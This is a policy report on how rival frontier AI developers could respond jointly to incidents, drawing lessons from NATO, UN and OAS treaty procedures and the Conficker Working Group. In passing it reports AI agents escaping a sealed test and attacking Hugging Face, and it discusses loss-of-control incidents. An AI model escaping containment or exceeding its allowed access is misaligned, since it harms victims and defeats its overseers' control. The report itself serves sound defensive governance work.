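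A permanent organisation might turn some of these intentions into rules. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to found the body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the name is tentative. The three companies had apparently not announced a launch by early December, so the authority is best treated as a plan, known mostly from anonymous sources.

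The most detailed account of the authority's intended work is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article based on The Information's report. The authority would support outside testing of models before release and accredit the auditors. It would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents and spell out how they should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

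Membership was also undecided. The planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the authority could become a barrier to entry, with a few large companies writing rules that smaller competitors have to follow.

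The companies took FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms, as their model. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its power rests on federal law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. A body that three AI companies set up on their own would have no such legal backing, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave.

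The companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. Stan notes that nobody has specified what enforcement powers the authority would have.

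Even with strong powers, a standards body might not be able to respond to an incident. Its reported functions are the kind that take months, and its incident rules cover only reporting. It could still help by requiring members to warn one another within a few hours and by having its permanent staff keep the contact list up to date, but neither task is among the functions reported so far.

One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that such a body would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation. The planners implicitly reply that the authority would be better able to act than the FMF and could take a direct part in testing. If that happens, it would be a real difference, but it would mainly improve what developers know about a model before release.

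### How two developers handled the encryption findings

The closest that frontier developers are known to have come to a joint response was in December 2026, and the companies involved did not mention any of these arrangements in their account of it. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say that they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when it publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of encryption standards that rely on different mathematics.

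In parallel, the two companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. Both are strengthening the safeguards on their models, including models they use only internally, so that the models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

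Two competing developers took these mitigation measures, so the case meets part of the definition of a joint response. It is less clear that they acted under a prior arrangement. The statement mentions no joint body, and the government seems to have been the main point of contact for both. Because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, outsiders cannot tell how long they took to learn of each other's findings or to agree on what to do. The case is good evidence that two rivals can coordinate technical measures and a public message, but it provides little evidence of how fast they can do so.

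The findings did not call for a response within hours, and both companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. But the news spread quickly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the two companies tried to calm fears. The joint statement appeared three days after the government's announcement. The companies had been consulting the government about disclosure for some time, so they could perhaps have had a common explanation ready for the first day.

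The new safeguards also cover only two companies' models. An attacker whom Claude refuses to help might turn to another developer's model, and the statement notes that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Google and Meta may have taken similar precautions. CNA reports that the encryption findings came up at the Accord meeting on 3 December, where the task force and the companies repeated the government's view that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The meeting was about auditors and board committees, but it let all six signatories discuss a security problem one day after it became public. This suggests that regular contact can be useful in ways its organisers did not plan, although the White House's account mentions no joint measure resulting from the discussion.

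The table covers what was public by early December 2026. "None known" means the published accounts describe no such procedure, power or use.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What they promised | Who can convene it | Can it decide anything? | Use under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | To share three kinds of safety information for limited uses | No emergency procedure known | No joint powers known | None known; reportedly used against model copying |
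| Cyber-defence letter, August 2026 | Over 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Support for stronger cyber defences, without set sums | None known | No | None known |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Internal controls, audits and board oversight; regular meetings on standards | In practice, the White House | It can set voluntary standards and dates | Discussed the encryption findings a day after they became public; no joint measure known |
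| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list of 10 November | Means of shutting down their own models; information sharing and early warning | None known | No | None known |
| Standards Authority, planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders; other members undecided | Standards for testing, incident reporting and auditors | Undecided | Enforcement powers not set out | Not yet launched |
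| Handling of the encryption findings, December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, with the US government | Restricted access, stronger safeguards, faster migration | No standing procedure known | The two companies agreed case by case | Yes for public communication; timing of the technical measures withheld |

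## What alliance treaties promise and how fast they have worked

Since the 1940s, states have signed treaties containing two kinds of promise that the developers' arrangements lack. In **collective defence**, members promise to help any member attacked from outside the group. In **collective security**, members promise to act against whichever party endangers the peace, including a fellow member. States also form coalitions against a single threat without any standing promise, and these usually dissolve once the threat has passed.

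### What a member has to do

The best-known promise of collective defence is Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), which now binds 32 countries in Europe and North America. If one of them suffers an armed attack, the others must treat it as an attack on themselves. Each must help at once by taking "such action as it deems necessary", so it can choose how to help and need not send soldiers. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, the European negotiators wanted the United States to commit its forces automatically, but the Americans refused. Michel (2024), who directed NATO policy at the Pentagon from 2000 to 2002, explains that Congress did not want to hand its power to declare war to an international body.

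NATO also requires the victim's request or consent before members act jointly, so a country may deal with an attack by itself. If AI developers copied Article 5, a developer that preferred to keep a breach quiet could likewise handle it alone.

The threshold in Article 4 is much lower. Members must consult whenever one of them believes that its own or another member's security is at risk. The member that asks doesn't have to prove anything or win a vote, but the others owe it only a discussion. Members had invoked the article nine times by 23 September 2025, including five times at Türkiye's request, according to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*.

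The United Nations Security Council is responsible for collective security. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent. In Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 lets it order members to cut trade, transport and communications with the offender, and Article 42 lets it use force if those measures are inadequate. The offender may be a UN member, even one with a seat on the Council.

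Before any of this, the Council can call for provisional measures under Article 40, such as a ceasefire, to keep the situation from getting worse. These measures do not affect the "rights, claims, or position" of the parties, so a state that accepts a ceasefire does not admit that it started the war. If a company's rivals asked it to suspend a test while everyone checked their logs, it would want the same assurance that suspending the test was not an admission of fault.

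The Charter's plan for supplying the Council with troops failed. The members promise in Article 43 to provide forces and facilities under special agreements, which they were to negotiate "as soon as possible", but no state has ever concluded one. Article 51 partly makes up for this by letting a state under attack defend itself, with help from others, until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

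The Rio Treaty of 1947 (the Organization of American States' *Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance*) combines both promises. Under Article 3, an armed attack on one American state counts as an attack on all, and each must help. Until the members have met, each may choose its own immediate measures, much as in NATO. In a conflict between members, Article 7 requires the others to call on both sides to stop fighting and restore the situation that existed before. The others consider any refusal when deciding who the aggressor is.

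The Rio Treaty's members can agree on measures listed in Article 8, which range from recalling ambassadors to cutting trade and communications to using armed force. Under Article 20, such a decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, except that no state has to use armed force without its consent. A NATO ally, by contrast, cannot be bound to a particular measure that it opposed. A state cannot leave either treaty in the middle of a crisis, because it has to give one year's notice under the NATO treaty and two years' under the Rio Treaty.

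Members of a coalition owe each other nothing until the threat appears. *The Coalition* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists rivals that joined forces, among them Athens and Sparta against Persia, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI wants states to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, and it compares the agreement it proposes to these coalitions. Unlike NATO, it says, they aim to defeat a threat rather than deter one, and they last only as long as the threat does.

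These cases are good evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. But MIRI picked cases in which a coalition did form, so they don't indicate how often rivals fail to form one. Most were also wars that lasted years, which left time to negotiate during the fighting. In an incident that does most of its harm in a day, developers would not finish negotiating terms before it ended.

### Councils, committees and silence

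The North Atlantic Treaty itself created only one body, the North Atlantic Council. Under Article 9, every member has a seat on the Council, which must be able "to meet promptly at any time". Article 28 of the UN Charter is stricter, since each Security Council member must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times.

NATO made its council permanent only in 1952. *Foundations of the Alliance and NATO* reproduces early rules that let the members' ambassadors in Washington act for their governments so that the council could meet quickly. Today each ally keeps an ambassador, called a permanent representative, at the headquarters in Brussels. The ambassadors meet at least once a week, and their decisions have the same status as those of presidents and prime ministers, according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*. But they act on instructions from their capitals, so even if they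 assemble within an hour, they may still have to wait for a minister to call back.

The North Atlantic Council and the UN Security Council can both set up subsidiary committees, under Article 9 of the NATO treaty and Article 29 of the UN Charter respectively. In NATO, these committees settle most questions before the council sees them. The senior military committee is the Military Committee, which has its own staff and, like the council, decides by consensus.

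NATO makes decisions at every level by consensus, which means that members consult, without ever voting, until they reach a decision all of them can accept. If an ambassador has no instructions yet, the chair can circulate a written proposal under a **silence procedure**, which means the proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. According to Michel, a member "breaks silence" by objecting in writing, and the proposal then normally goes back to a committee. NATO doesn't publish the names of members who object, though other members sometimes leak them.

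The procedure helps governments that can tolerate a decision but not endorse it. In 1999 NATO was preparing to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and polls found 95 percent of Greeks opposed. The Congressional Research Service (2003) notes that Greece was plainly uncomfortable but chose not to object. The campaign went ahead, and Greece stayed out of the combat. A developer might likewise let a joint measure pass when its lawyers would not have approved a public "yes" in time. But if an incident happens at three in the morning and the deadline is short, a company that has not read the message could be counted as supporting a measure it would have opposed.

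Consensus can also stop the alliance from helping a member. In February 2003 Türkiye feared an attack from Iraq and asked NATO to plan its defence. France, Germany and Belgium objected. After several days Belgium and Germany agreed to move the request to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat, and the committee quickly approved it. NATO dissolved that committee in 2010, after France had rejoined the alliance's military structures, so members can no longer get around an objection this way.

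The Rio Treaty's members decide by vote in the organ of consultation, a meeting of foreign ministers that any member can request. Until the ministers can assemble, Article 12 allows a standing board of ambassadors to act provisionally in their place. A decision needs the votes of two thirds of the states that have ratified the treaty, so staying away has the same effect as voting against. In a dispute between American states, Article 18 bars those directly interested from voting.

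Security Council decisions on anything other than procedure need nine votes and the agreement of the permanent members. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

### How quickly the councils acted

The Rio Treaty's provisional organ acted quickly in the Cuban missile crisis. On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons there. The next day the OAS Council, acting provisionally for the foreign ministers, recommended that members take measures including armed force. Nineteen states voted in favour and none against. Uruguay abstained because its delegate had no instructions, and voted in favour a day later. Kennedy signed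 the blockade order on the evening of 23 October, after the Council's vote, and it took effect on 24 October.

The council voted less than a day after the announcement, but Kennedy had known about the missiles since 16 October. American officials had spent six days working out the plan in secret before they asked anyone to vote on it. Developers could not count on having that much time to prepare in a fast-moving incident.

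NATO had no plan when it began deciding how to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Buckley (2006), who was NATO's assistant secretary general for defence planning and operations at the time, recalls that the alliance had hardly discussed terrorism before and that no government had given his staff any guidance. The first plane hit the World Trade Center at 14:46 Brussels time. That evening Buckley and his colleagues drafted a statement invoking Article 5. At about 7:30 the next morning he gave it to the secretary general, Lord Robertson, who had it sent to the American authorities. President Bush had signalled his support by the time the council met.

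Almost every delegation at that meeting was ready to approve the draft. A few first wanted to know whether each ally would remain free to choose its own response, and whether NATO could take military action without a further decision. The council adjourned while the legal adviser wrote a memorandum, then approved the text unanimously in the evening. Uncertainty about what the allies had promised 52 years earlier had delayed approval by part of a day.

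NATO and Michel both say the decision came within 24 hours of the attacks, but that would have meant by early afternoon on 12 September. Buckley writes that the statement appeared less than 16 hours after it left his office. Counting from 7:30, the whole process took about 27 to 33 hours.

NATO (2001) stated on 12 September that the attack would fall under Article 5 "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad". This condition let the allies commit themselves before anyone could prove who had sent the hijackers.

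Practical help took much longer. The council confirmed on 2 October, after a briefing on the investigation, that the attack fell under Article 5. Two days later the allies agreed on eight measures that the United States had requested, including sharing intelligence, opening airspace and ports to military traffic, and making radar aircraft available (NATO, 2001). Those aircraft began patrolling over the United States on 9 October, four weeks after the attacks. The case is good evidence that allies can agree on a statement of support in little more than a day, but not that they can act together that fast.

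The Security Council also responded quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, but it failed because Russia, as a permanent member, had a veto. On 25 February the Council voted on a draft resolution that deplored the invasion and required Russia to withdraw its troops. Eleven members voted in favour, three abstained, and Russia, which held the Council's presidency that month, vetoed it. A faster procedure would not have changed the result. On the day of the invasion, eight NATO allies had asked for consultations under Article 4, in which Russia, as a non-member, had no part.

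John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told NATO's council in 1954 that in a sudden emergency it was more important to act than to discuss. The allies followed that principle when Russian drones flew into Poland in September 2025. Poland's army saw the first signs of a large attack on Ukraine at 22:06 on 9 September. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that drones violated Polish airspace 19 times, first at about 23:30 and last at about 6:30 the next morning (LaPresse, 2025).

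MILMAG's *Polish military engaged Russian drones over Poland* (2025) reports that the operational commander of Poland's armed forces immediately ordered defensive procedures and decided which drones to destroy. NATO (2025) lists Polish and Dutch fighters, an Italian radar aircraft and German Patriot air defence systems among the forces involved. The Polish government's *Poland moves to invoke NATO Article 4 after airspace violation* reports that the Polish military confirmed downing three drones, the last at 6:45. The North Atlantic Council discussed the incident later that morning at a meeting that Fox News reports was already planned.

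The allies could respond overnight because they already had aircraft and a chain of command in place. The Dutch fighters had arrived on 1 September and were due to stay until the end of the year, according to UNN's *Tusk states that 19 Russian drones flew into Polish territory*. The council later focused mostly on the next incursion. NATO soon launched Eastern Sentry, which it describes as adding flexibility and strength to its forces in the region (NATO, 2025).

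A spokesman quoted by SpaceWar said this was the first time NATO aircraft had engaged potential threats in allied airspace, so the evidence comes from one night. The commander targeted only drones that could pose a threat, so the small number shot down is not by itself a sign of failure.

On 19 September, three armed Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace. NATO aircraft responded that day (NATO, 2025), and the council consulted on 23 September. The four-day wait did no obvious harm, because NATO could send the aircraft without the council. The allies still disagreed about how far such a response should go. After the meeting, Secretary General Mark Rutte said that acting quickly did not always mean shooting a plane down immediately, while Poland was vowing to shoot down intruding "objects" on its own authority, according to Breaking Defense.

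| Case | Starting point | Council meeting or vote | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAS, Cuba | Kennedy's announcement, evening of 22 October 1962 | 23 October | Less than a day | Recommended measures, including force |
| NATO, attacks on the US | 14:46 Brussels time, 11 September 2001 | Evening of 12 September | About 27 to 33 hours | Conditional promise; eight measures agreed on 4 October |
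| NATO, Türkiye | Request for help, February 2003 | After a stand-off in the council | Several days | Defence plans approved in another committee |
| UN, Ukraine | Invasion, 24 February 2022 | 25 February | One day | Russian veto |
| NATO, Poland | First violation, about 23:30 on 9 September 2025 | Morning of 10 September | Over seven hours | Consultation after the aircraft had responded |
| NATO, Estonia | Violation, 19 September 2025 | 23 September | Four days | Consultation and a joint statement |

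### When a member's own model causes the harm

If OpenAI and Hugging Face had belonged to the same alliance in July 2026, collective defence would have suited the case badly. Members promise to help each other against outsiders, and under a consensus rule OpenAI could have blocked any joint measure. Collective defence is much better suited to stolen weights or an attack by criminals, because the victim and its rivals then want the same thing.

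A coalition would work if the developer wanted to stop its model as much as everyone else did. A company that had lost control of its agents might well ask rivals and cloud providers for help. MIRI concedes that AI isn't an external threat in the way a hostile state is, though it thinks people could come to see it as one. A coalition would struggle if the developer didn't believe there was a threat. On 27 June OpenAI's staff received an alarm and let the activity continue, and coalition partners would have had no agreed right to challenge that decision.

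Collective security fits best because its rules allow for a member being the source of the danger. Developers would do better to copy the Rio Treaty than the UN Charter, since a veto for the largest companies would protect the members most likely to be running the model in question. Under the Rio Treaty, a member directly interested in a dispute cannot vote on it. A developer whose model is involved should likewise lose its vote but still take part in the discussion, because it knows the model best and usually has to carry out the shutdown. Article 32 of the UN Charter similarly invites states without a seat on the Security Council to join discussions of their own disputes without a vote.

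But members can exclude an interested party only if they know who it is. On 13 July neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew whose agents were responsible, so OpenAI would have had a vote like any other member. This may not be a serious problem, because a company that doesn't suspect itself has little reason to obstruct a request that all members check their test schedules.

The rule fails when an incident involves several members. Irregular's warning in late July concerned four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. Under the Rio Treaty's rules, a group of six needs four votes to make a decision. Excluding those four companies would have left only Amazon and Microsoft to vote, too few for a decision. If a flaw affected every leading model, no member could vote.

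In most of the 2026 incidents, a right to require consultation would have mattered more than a binding vote. Hugging Face could have demanded an answer from every developer on 13 July if any member could oblige the others to consult, as under Article 4. Companies would also have had less reason to hesitate before suspending a test if complying implied no admission of fault, as under Article 40.

Developers might also be able to bind themselves more tightly than NATO's members do. Those members are sovereign, and the consensus rule exists largely to keep them so. No outside body can make an ally send troops. A developer could sign a contract to carry out a council's decisions, and a court could enforce the contract. Developers could bind themselves only within the law, however, and a government could overrule their council by ordering a company to keep a service running.

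Developers' representatives would also answer to people outside the council. Under Article 11 of the North Atlantic Treaty, each ally carries out its obligations according to its own constitution. For operations beyond NATO territory that don't fall under Article 5, Michel notes, German law requires a simple majority in parliament and Hungarian law requires two thirds. A developer's directors answer to shareholders, and a customer that loses its service may sue. A duty officer who agreed overnight to suspend a large customer would need to know that the company would stand by the decision.

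Developers cannot use force. Their strongest measures are cutting off accounts, computing power and connections, which resemble the measures in Article 41 of the UN Charter. In principle, developers could agree to make all of these binding, as the Rio Treaty does for every joint measure except armed force. But only a government could seize a thief's machines. Developers would also get little of the deterrence that NATO expects from Article 5, because a promise of joint action might discourage a thief but would not stop an AI agent from escaping a badly sealed test.

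## How a standing council and its committees could be organised

A right to call a consultation is of little use unless someone is available to respond. NATO keeps ambassadors in Brussels for this purpose, but the agreements that AI developers published in 2025 and 2026 name no equivalent. Three designs from 2026 cover parts of what a developers' council would need. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a government clearinghouse that passes reports from AI companies to groups of experts. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a dedicated sharing organisation like those in finance and energy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by researchers at Chinese institutions, has a chapter on coordinated response that deals mostly with countries. The first two focus on getting warnings to the right people and leave open how rivals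 would vote.

### Members and their representatives

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are the obvious founders, since they already have a legal agreement to share information and a group of six can assemble quickly. But this council would leave out xAI, the Chinese developers, and Hugging Face and Irregular, the companies that noticed trouble first in July 2026. Giving them all a vote would slow decisions and spread the details of unrepaired flaws more widely.

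The council could avoid much of this problem by separating the right to vote from the right to send and receive warnings. A few developers would vote, while cloud providers, testing companies and government evaluators would be on the alert list. To decide who does what, the council could use the World Internet Conference's principle that each participant's role should match its actual control over models, interfaces and permissions, its access to information and its ability to respond. Under that principle, a cloud provider that hosts a stolen model should join the meeting about the theft even if it trains no models.

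The rank of the representatives matters as much as their number. Chief executives can commit their companies to anything but may be unreachable, and the security engineers who answer within minutes may not be allowed to cut off a large customer. Companies could use both, with executives meeting a few times a year to set the rules and duty officers meeting in emergencies. Without written authority for a list of measures, the duty officers would have to wait for instructions, as NATO's ambassadors do. *AI Security Priorities* likewise treats clear authority for disruptive steps, such as disabling an application or pausing a model's further training, as a condition of effective response.

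Companies of this size can afford round-the-clock cover. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours each, or five or six after allowing for holidays and illness. An on-call rota, in which engineers take turns being reachable by phone overnight, costs less but adds some minutes to each response. Either way, the officer needs written criteria for when to act, as became clear in June when OpenAI's staff did not act on an alarm.

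### Channels and the right to call a meeting

Intruders inside a company can read its email and chat, so the council needs a channel that doesn't depend on any member's network or login system. Such a channel is hard to find because Google and Microsoft supply much of the world's office software. A conference line with an outside provider and a printed list of phone numbers would work as a fallback. Callers also need to prove who they are, for example with security keys that members exchange in advance, because a forged alert could trick several companies into shutting down a service. *AI Security Priorities* advises treating the information-sharing system as a high-value target.

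Any member should be able to call a meeting alone. Requiring a second or a majority would take time and let the company responsible for an incident delay the discussion. There would be some false alarms, each taking up perhaps half an hour for six duty officers. The council's permanent staff should have the same right, so that a victim or a testing company outside the council can get a meeting by ringing one number.

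Some meetings could start without anyone requesting them. Mehta wants the clearinghouse to watch for "correlation signals", such as the same class of jailbreak working against two or more companies' systems within a set period. He would use these signals to rank reports, but a council could also use them to trigger meetings. He argues that no single company can see such patterns and concedes that the measurements needed to detect them don't exist yet.

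### Quorum and voting

A quorum is the number of members who must take part for a decision to count. Suppose the council has six members, and each answers an emergency call within an hour with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that exactly *k* of them answer is

*P*(*k*) = C(6, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(6 − *k*)

where C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of six. This gives 53.1% for all six, 35.4% for exactly five and 9.8% for exactly four. At least five members therefore answer 89% of the time, and at least four answer 98% of the time. A council that needs everybody would fail to assemble within the hour in almost half of all emergencies. One that needs four would fail about once in 63.

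Suppose also that each member who answers opposes the proposal with probability 0.2, again independently. A given member then votes in favour with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 or, under a silence procedure, objects with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The table shows how often a proposal would pass within the hour under four rules.

| Rule | Nobody opposes the proposal | Each member who answers opposes it with probability 0.2 |
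|---|---|---|
| All six must vote in favour | 53% | 14% |
| Four of six must vote in favour | 98% | 78% |
| Silence procedure, one objection blocks | 100% | 30% |
| Silence procedure, three objections block | 100% | 92% |

Under a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless members object, so absent members can't hold it up. If nobody minds the proposal, this raises the chance of approval from 53% under a unanimous vote to 100%. But the procedure does little about disagreement. When members have doubts, a proposal is much less likely to pass under NATO's version, where a single objection blocks it, than in an ordinary vote with a threshold of four.

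Requiring three objections to block a proposal raises the figure to 92%, but a proposal could then pass with two members against it and the other four asleep. The council could prevent this by also requiring at least three members to vote in favour, which lowers the figure only to 90%.

Another drawback of the rule on silence is that, in 47% of emergencies, at least one of the six duty officers would not have answered within the hour, and their company would be bound by a measure they had never seen. Companies would accept this more readily for measures they can undo the next morning, such as suspending a test, than for those they can't, such as publishing the details of a flaw.

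All these figures assume that one member's failure to answer is independent of another's, which is doubtful. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have their headquarters on the American west coast, so an alert that reaches one headquarters at three in the morning reaches all six at that hour. A large cloud outage could also cut off several members at once, and the incident itself might cause the outage.

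Suppose instead that a common cause cuts off all six companies in 5% of emergencies, and that each company answers with probability 0.947 in the other 95%, which keeps the overall figure for each at 0.9. The chance that at least four answer falls from 98% to 95%, so the council fails to reach its quorum more than three times as often. Adding members would not help, because the common cause would cut them off too. Opinions can also be correlated. If one company's lawyers think a measure is illegal, the other five companies' lawyers may well agree.

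When failures to respond are independent, better staffing helps more than a more sophisticated rule. If each company's representative and deputy each answer with probability 0.9, the chance of reaching at least one of them is 0.99, and all six companies answer 94% of the time. The council needs deputies in other time zones and a second communication channel to guard against failures with a common cause, which can make several people unreachable at once.

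### When a member's own model is involved

Under the recusal rule borrowed from the Rio Treaty, a company can discuss its own case but not vote on it. The rule should apply to any company involved in the incident, whether or not it is at fault, so that a company can give up its vote without admitting anything.

Each withdrawal makes a fixed threshold harder to reach. If one of the six members withdraws and the council still needs four votes, it can get them within the hour at most 92% of the time. If two withdraw, all four remaining members must answer, and that maximum drops to 66%. If three withdraw, the council cannot reach four votes and so cannot make a decision.

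The council could instead require approval from two thirds of the members still entitled to vote. If two members could not vote, three of the remaining four would have to agree, and at least three would answer 95% of the time. But in a case like Irregular's warning in late July, Amazon and Microsoft alone could bind the four companies involved, and those companies would be unlikely to accept that. A sensible limit would be to let a council with fewer than four voting members make only recommendations.

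Mehta would go further and keep the expert groups independent of the companies whose reports they receive. He would fill them with government evaluators, academics and other outside experts, plus technical staff from the companies who serve in rotation and step aside when their employer is involved. He considers this independence most important for incidents in which developers may be losing control of a model. Recusal excludes the affected company's staff, who have a reason to play an incident down, but not staff from its rivals, who have a reason to exaggerate it because their companies gain customers if the affected service goes offline. Including outsiders helps with this problem. However, they would start with little knowledge of the model and depend on the affected company to explain it.

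### Who should run the secretariat

A secretariat is the permanent staff that keeps the contact list, receives alerts, takes minutes and decides which members are too closely involved to vote. It can make that decision fairly only if no member controls it.

Mehta gives the role to government. In his American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate them technically. Neither agency has the power to demand incident reports from AI companies, so he proposes starting with a voluntary trial. A government secretariat could bring in the police or pass on intelligence, but Mehta warns that officials could also use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, press companies to cooperate with intelligence services or punish those out of political favour. He would limit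 by law what officials may do with the reports, collect as little data as possible and let the scheme expire unless legislators renew it.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) as an alternative, through which companies in one industry warn each other about attacks. Members would pay fees, and those who wanted to receive warnings might also have to report their own incidents, which would discourage them from taking information without sharing any. More than 20 experts helped rank the paper's priorities, and information sharing came second in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, and they disclose that several recommendations, such as auditing and testing standards, could bring the company business. They do not list the ISAC among these.

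An ISAC would be quicker to set up than a government office with new legal powers, but it would depend on the companies it has to judge. Equal fees and a fixed-term director whom no single member could dismiss would reduce that dependence. Developers could begin with an ISAC and add a formal link to government later.

### Dividing the work among committees

The council itself should settle only questions that need the companies' consent. Three subsidiary committees could prepare those decisions and do the routine work.

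| Committee | Work during an incident | What it may do between council meetings | What it must bring to the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assessment | Finds out what happened, how severe it is and whose model may be involved | Ask members to search their logs; grade incidents; consult outside experts | A grade high enough to call for joint measures |
| Security operations | Turns findings into steps that engineers can take | Send technical warnings; update playbooks and contact lists; run drills | Suspension of a customer or service at several companies |
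| Legal and communications | Checks whether a measure is lawful; drafts notices to victims, authorities and the public | Prepare model agreements and statements; record who shared what | Joint statements and common publication dates |

Mehta instead divides the work by threat, with one group each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group keeps a playbook specifying who isolates a network, who revokes access and when to alert the US National Security Council. This gives each threat a team of specialists, but some incidents fall under two groups. The July attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack by agents that had escaped their developer's control, and the two groups might have lost time settling who was in charge. With committees divided by function, every incident follows the same route, and the technical committee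 can call in specialists from a list for each threat.

The technical committee would need a common scale of severity. Mehta suggests one for the amount of harm a model could do if it went wrong, which he calls effective compute at risk:

*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy and *R* its reach, each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the industry. Mehta's worked example is a research agent with *C* = 3 × 10²⁶ operations, *A* = 0.70 and *R* = 0.15, which gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because its developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, he uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above his illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest controls.

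The formula would have worked badly in July, because a model in a sealed test has almost no reach and so scores close to zero. Mehta sets a minimum value of *R* for very capable models and recalculates the score when a model's reach changes. But OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents had got out, so nobody would have known to recalculate. A committee would do better to grade an incident by what has already gone wrong and use the model's score only as background.

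Neither the council nor its committees could carry out most measures themselves. For example, only the company that issued a stolen key can revoke it. The security committee can recommend that the company do so, but the company may refuse. If the members have signed an agreement that makes council decisions binding, the company must act on a council decision, though its own engineers still do the work. Between council meetings, a committee can therefore ask, warn and prepare, but it can give orders only if the council has delegated that authority in advance.

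### The Conficker Working Group

The best-documented industry precedent is the Conficker Working Group, in which Microsoft, competing antivirus companies and competing internet registries worked together from early 2009 to fight a computer worm. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) recounts the group's history based on interviews with 15 participants. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the study and core members of the group reviewed it, so it mostly shows how insiders judged their own work, though several of them insisted that it not gloss over the failures.

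The Conficker worm spread within hours. For most of 20 November 2008, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to break into a monitoring system at the research institute SRI. The number began to rise at six in the evening and reached 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning. Every infected machine checked 250 web domains a day for new instructions from the worm's author. The worm generated these domains by a formula, so researchers who had worked out the formula could register them before the author did.

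The rivals organised themselves far more slowly. The group's mailing list dates from 28 January 2009, 68 days after the worm's release. Its founders agreed on a structure on 3 and 4 February, at a conference in Atlanta on the security of the domain system. The late start did no serious harm only because the worm's author had not yet used the infected machines for a major attack.

Once the group formed, it worked quickly. By 12 February it had registered every domain that the worm would try over the next ten days. The competing registries Verisign, Neustar and Afilias all took part. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, waived its fees, something nobody had asked it to do before. The companies pooled their data on infected machines at Georgia Tech, a university they regarded as neutral, and some limited how others could use the data. An earlier effort against another network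 of hijacked computers, Srizbi, had failed after about two weeks because the security firm FireEye could not keep paying for domains.

In late February the author released a version that would generate 50,000 domains a day from 1 April, across the registries of more than 100 countries. The Rendon Group writes that the defenders had less than three weeks to organise. Most of the national registries cooperated, although a few said their countries' rules forbade it, and on 1 April the group blocked every domain. A week later the author used direct connections between infected computers to install other malicious software on them, which blocking domains could not prevent.

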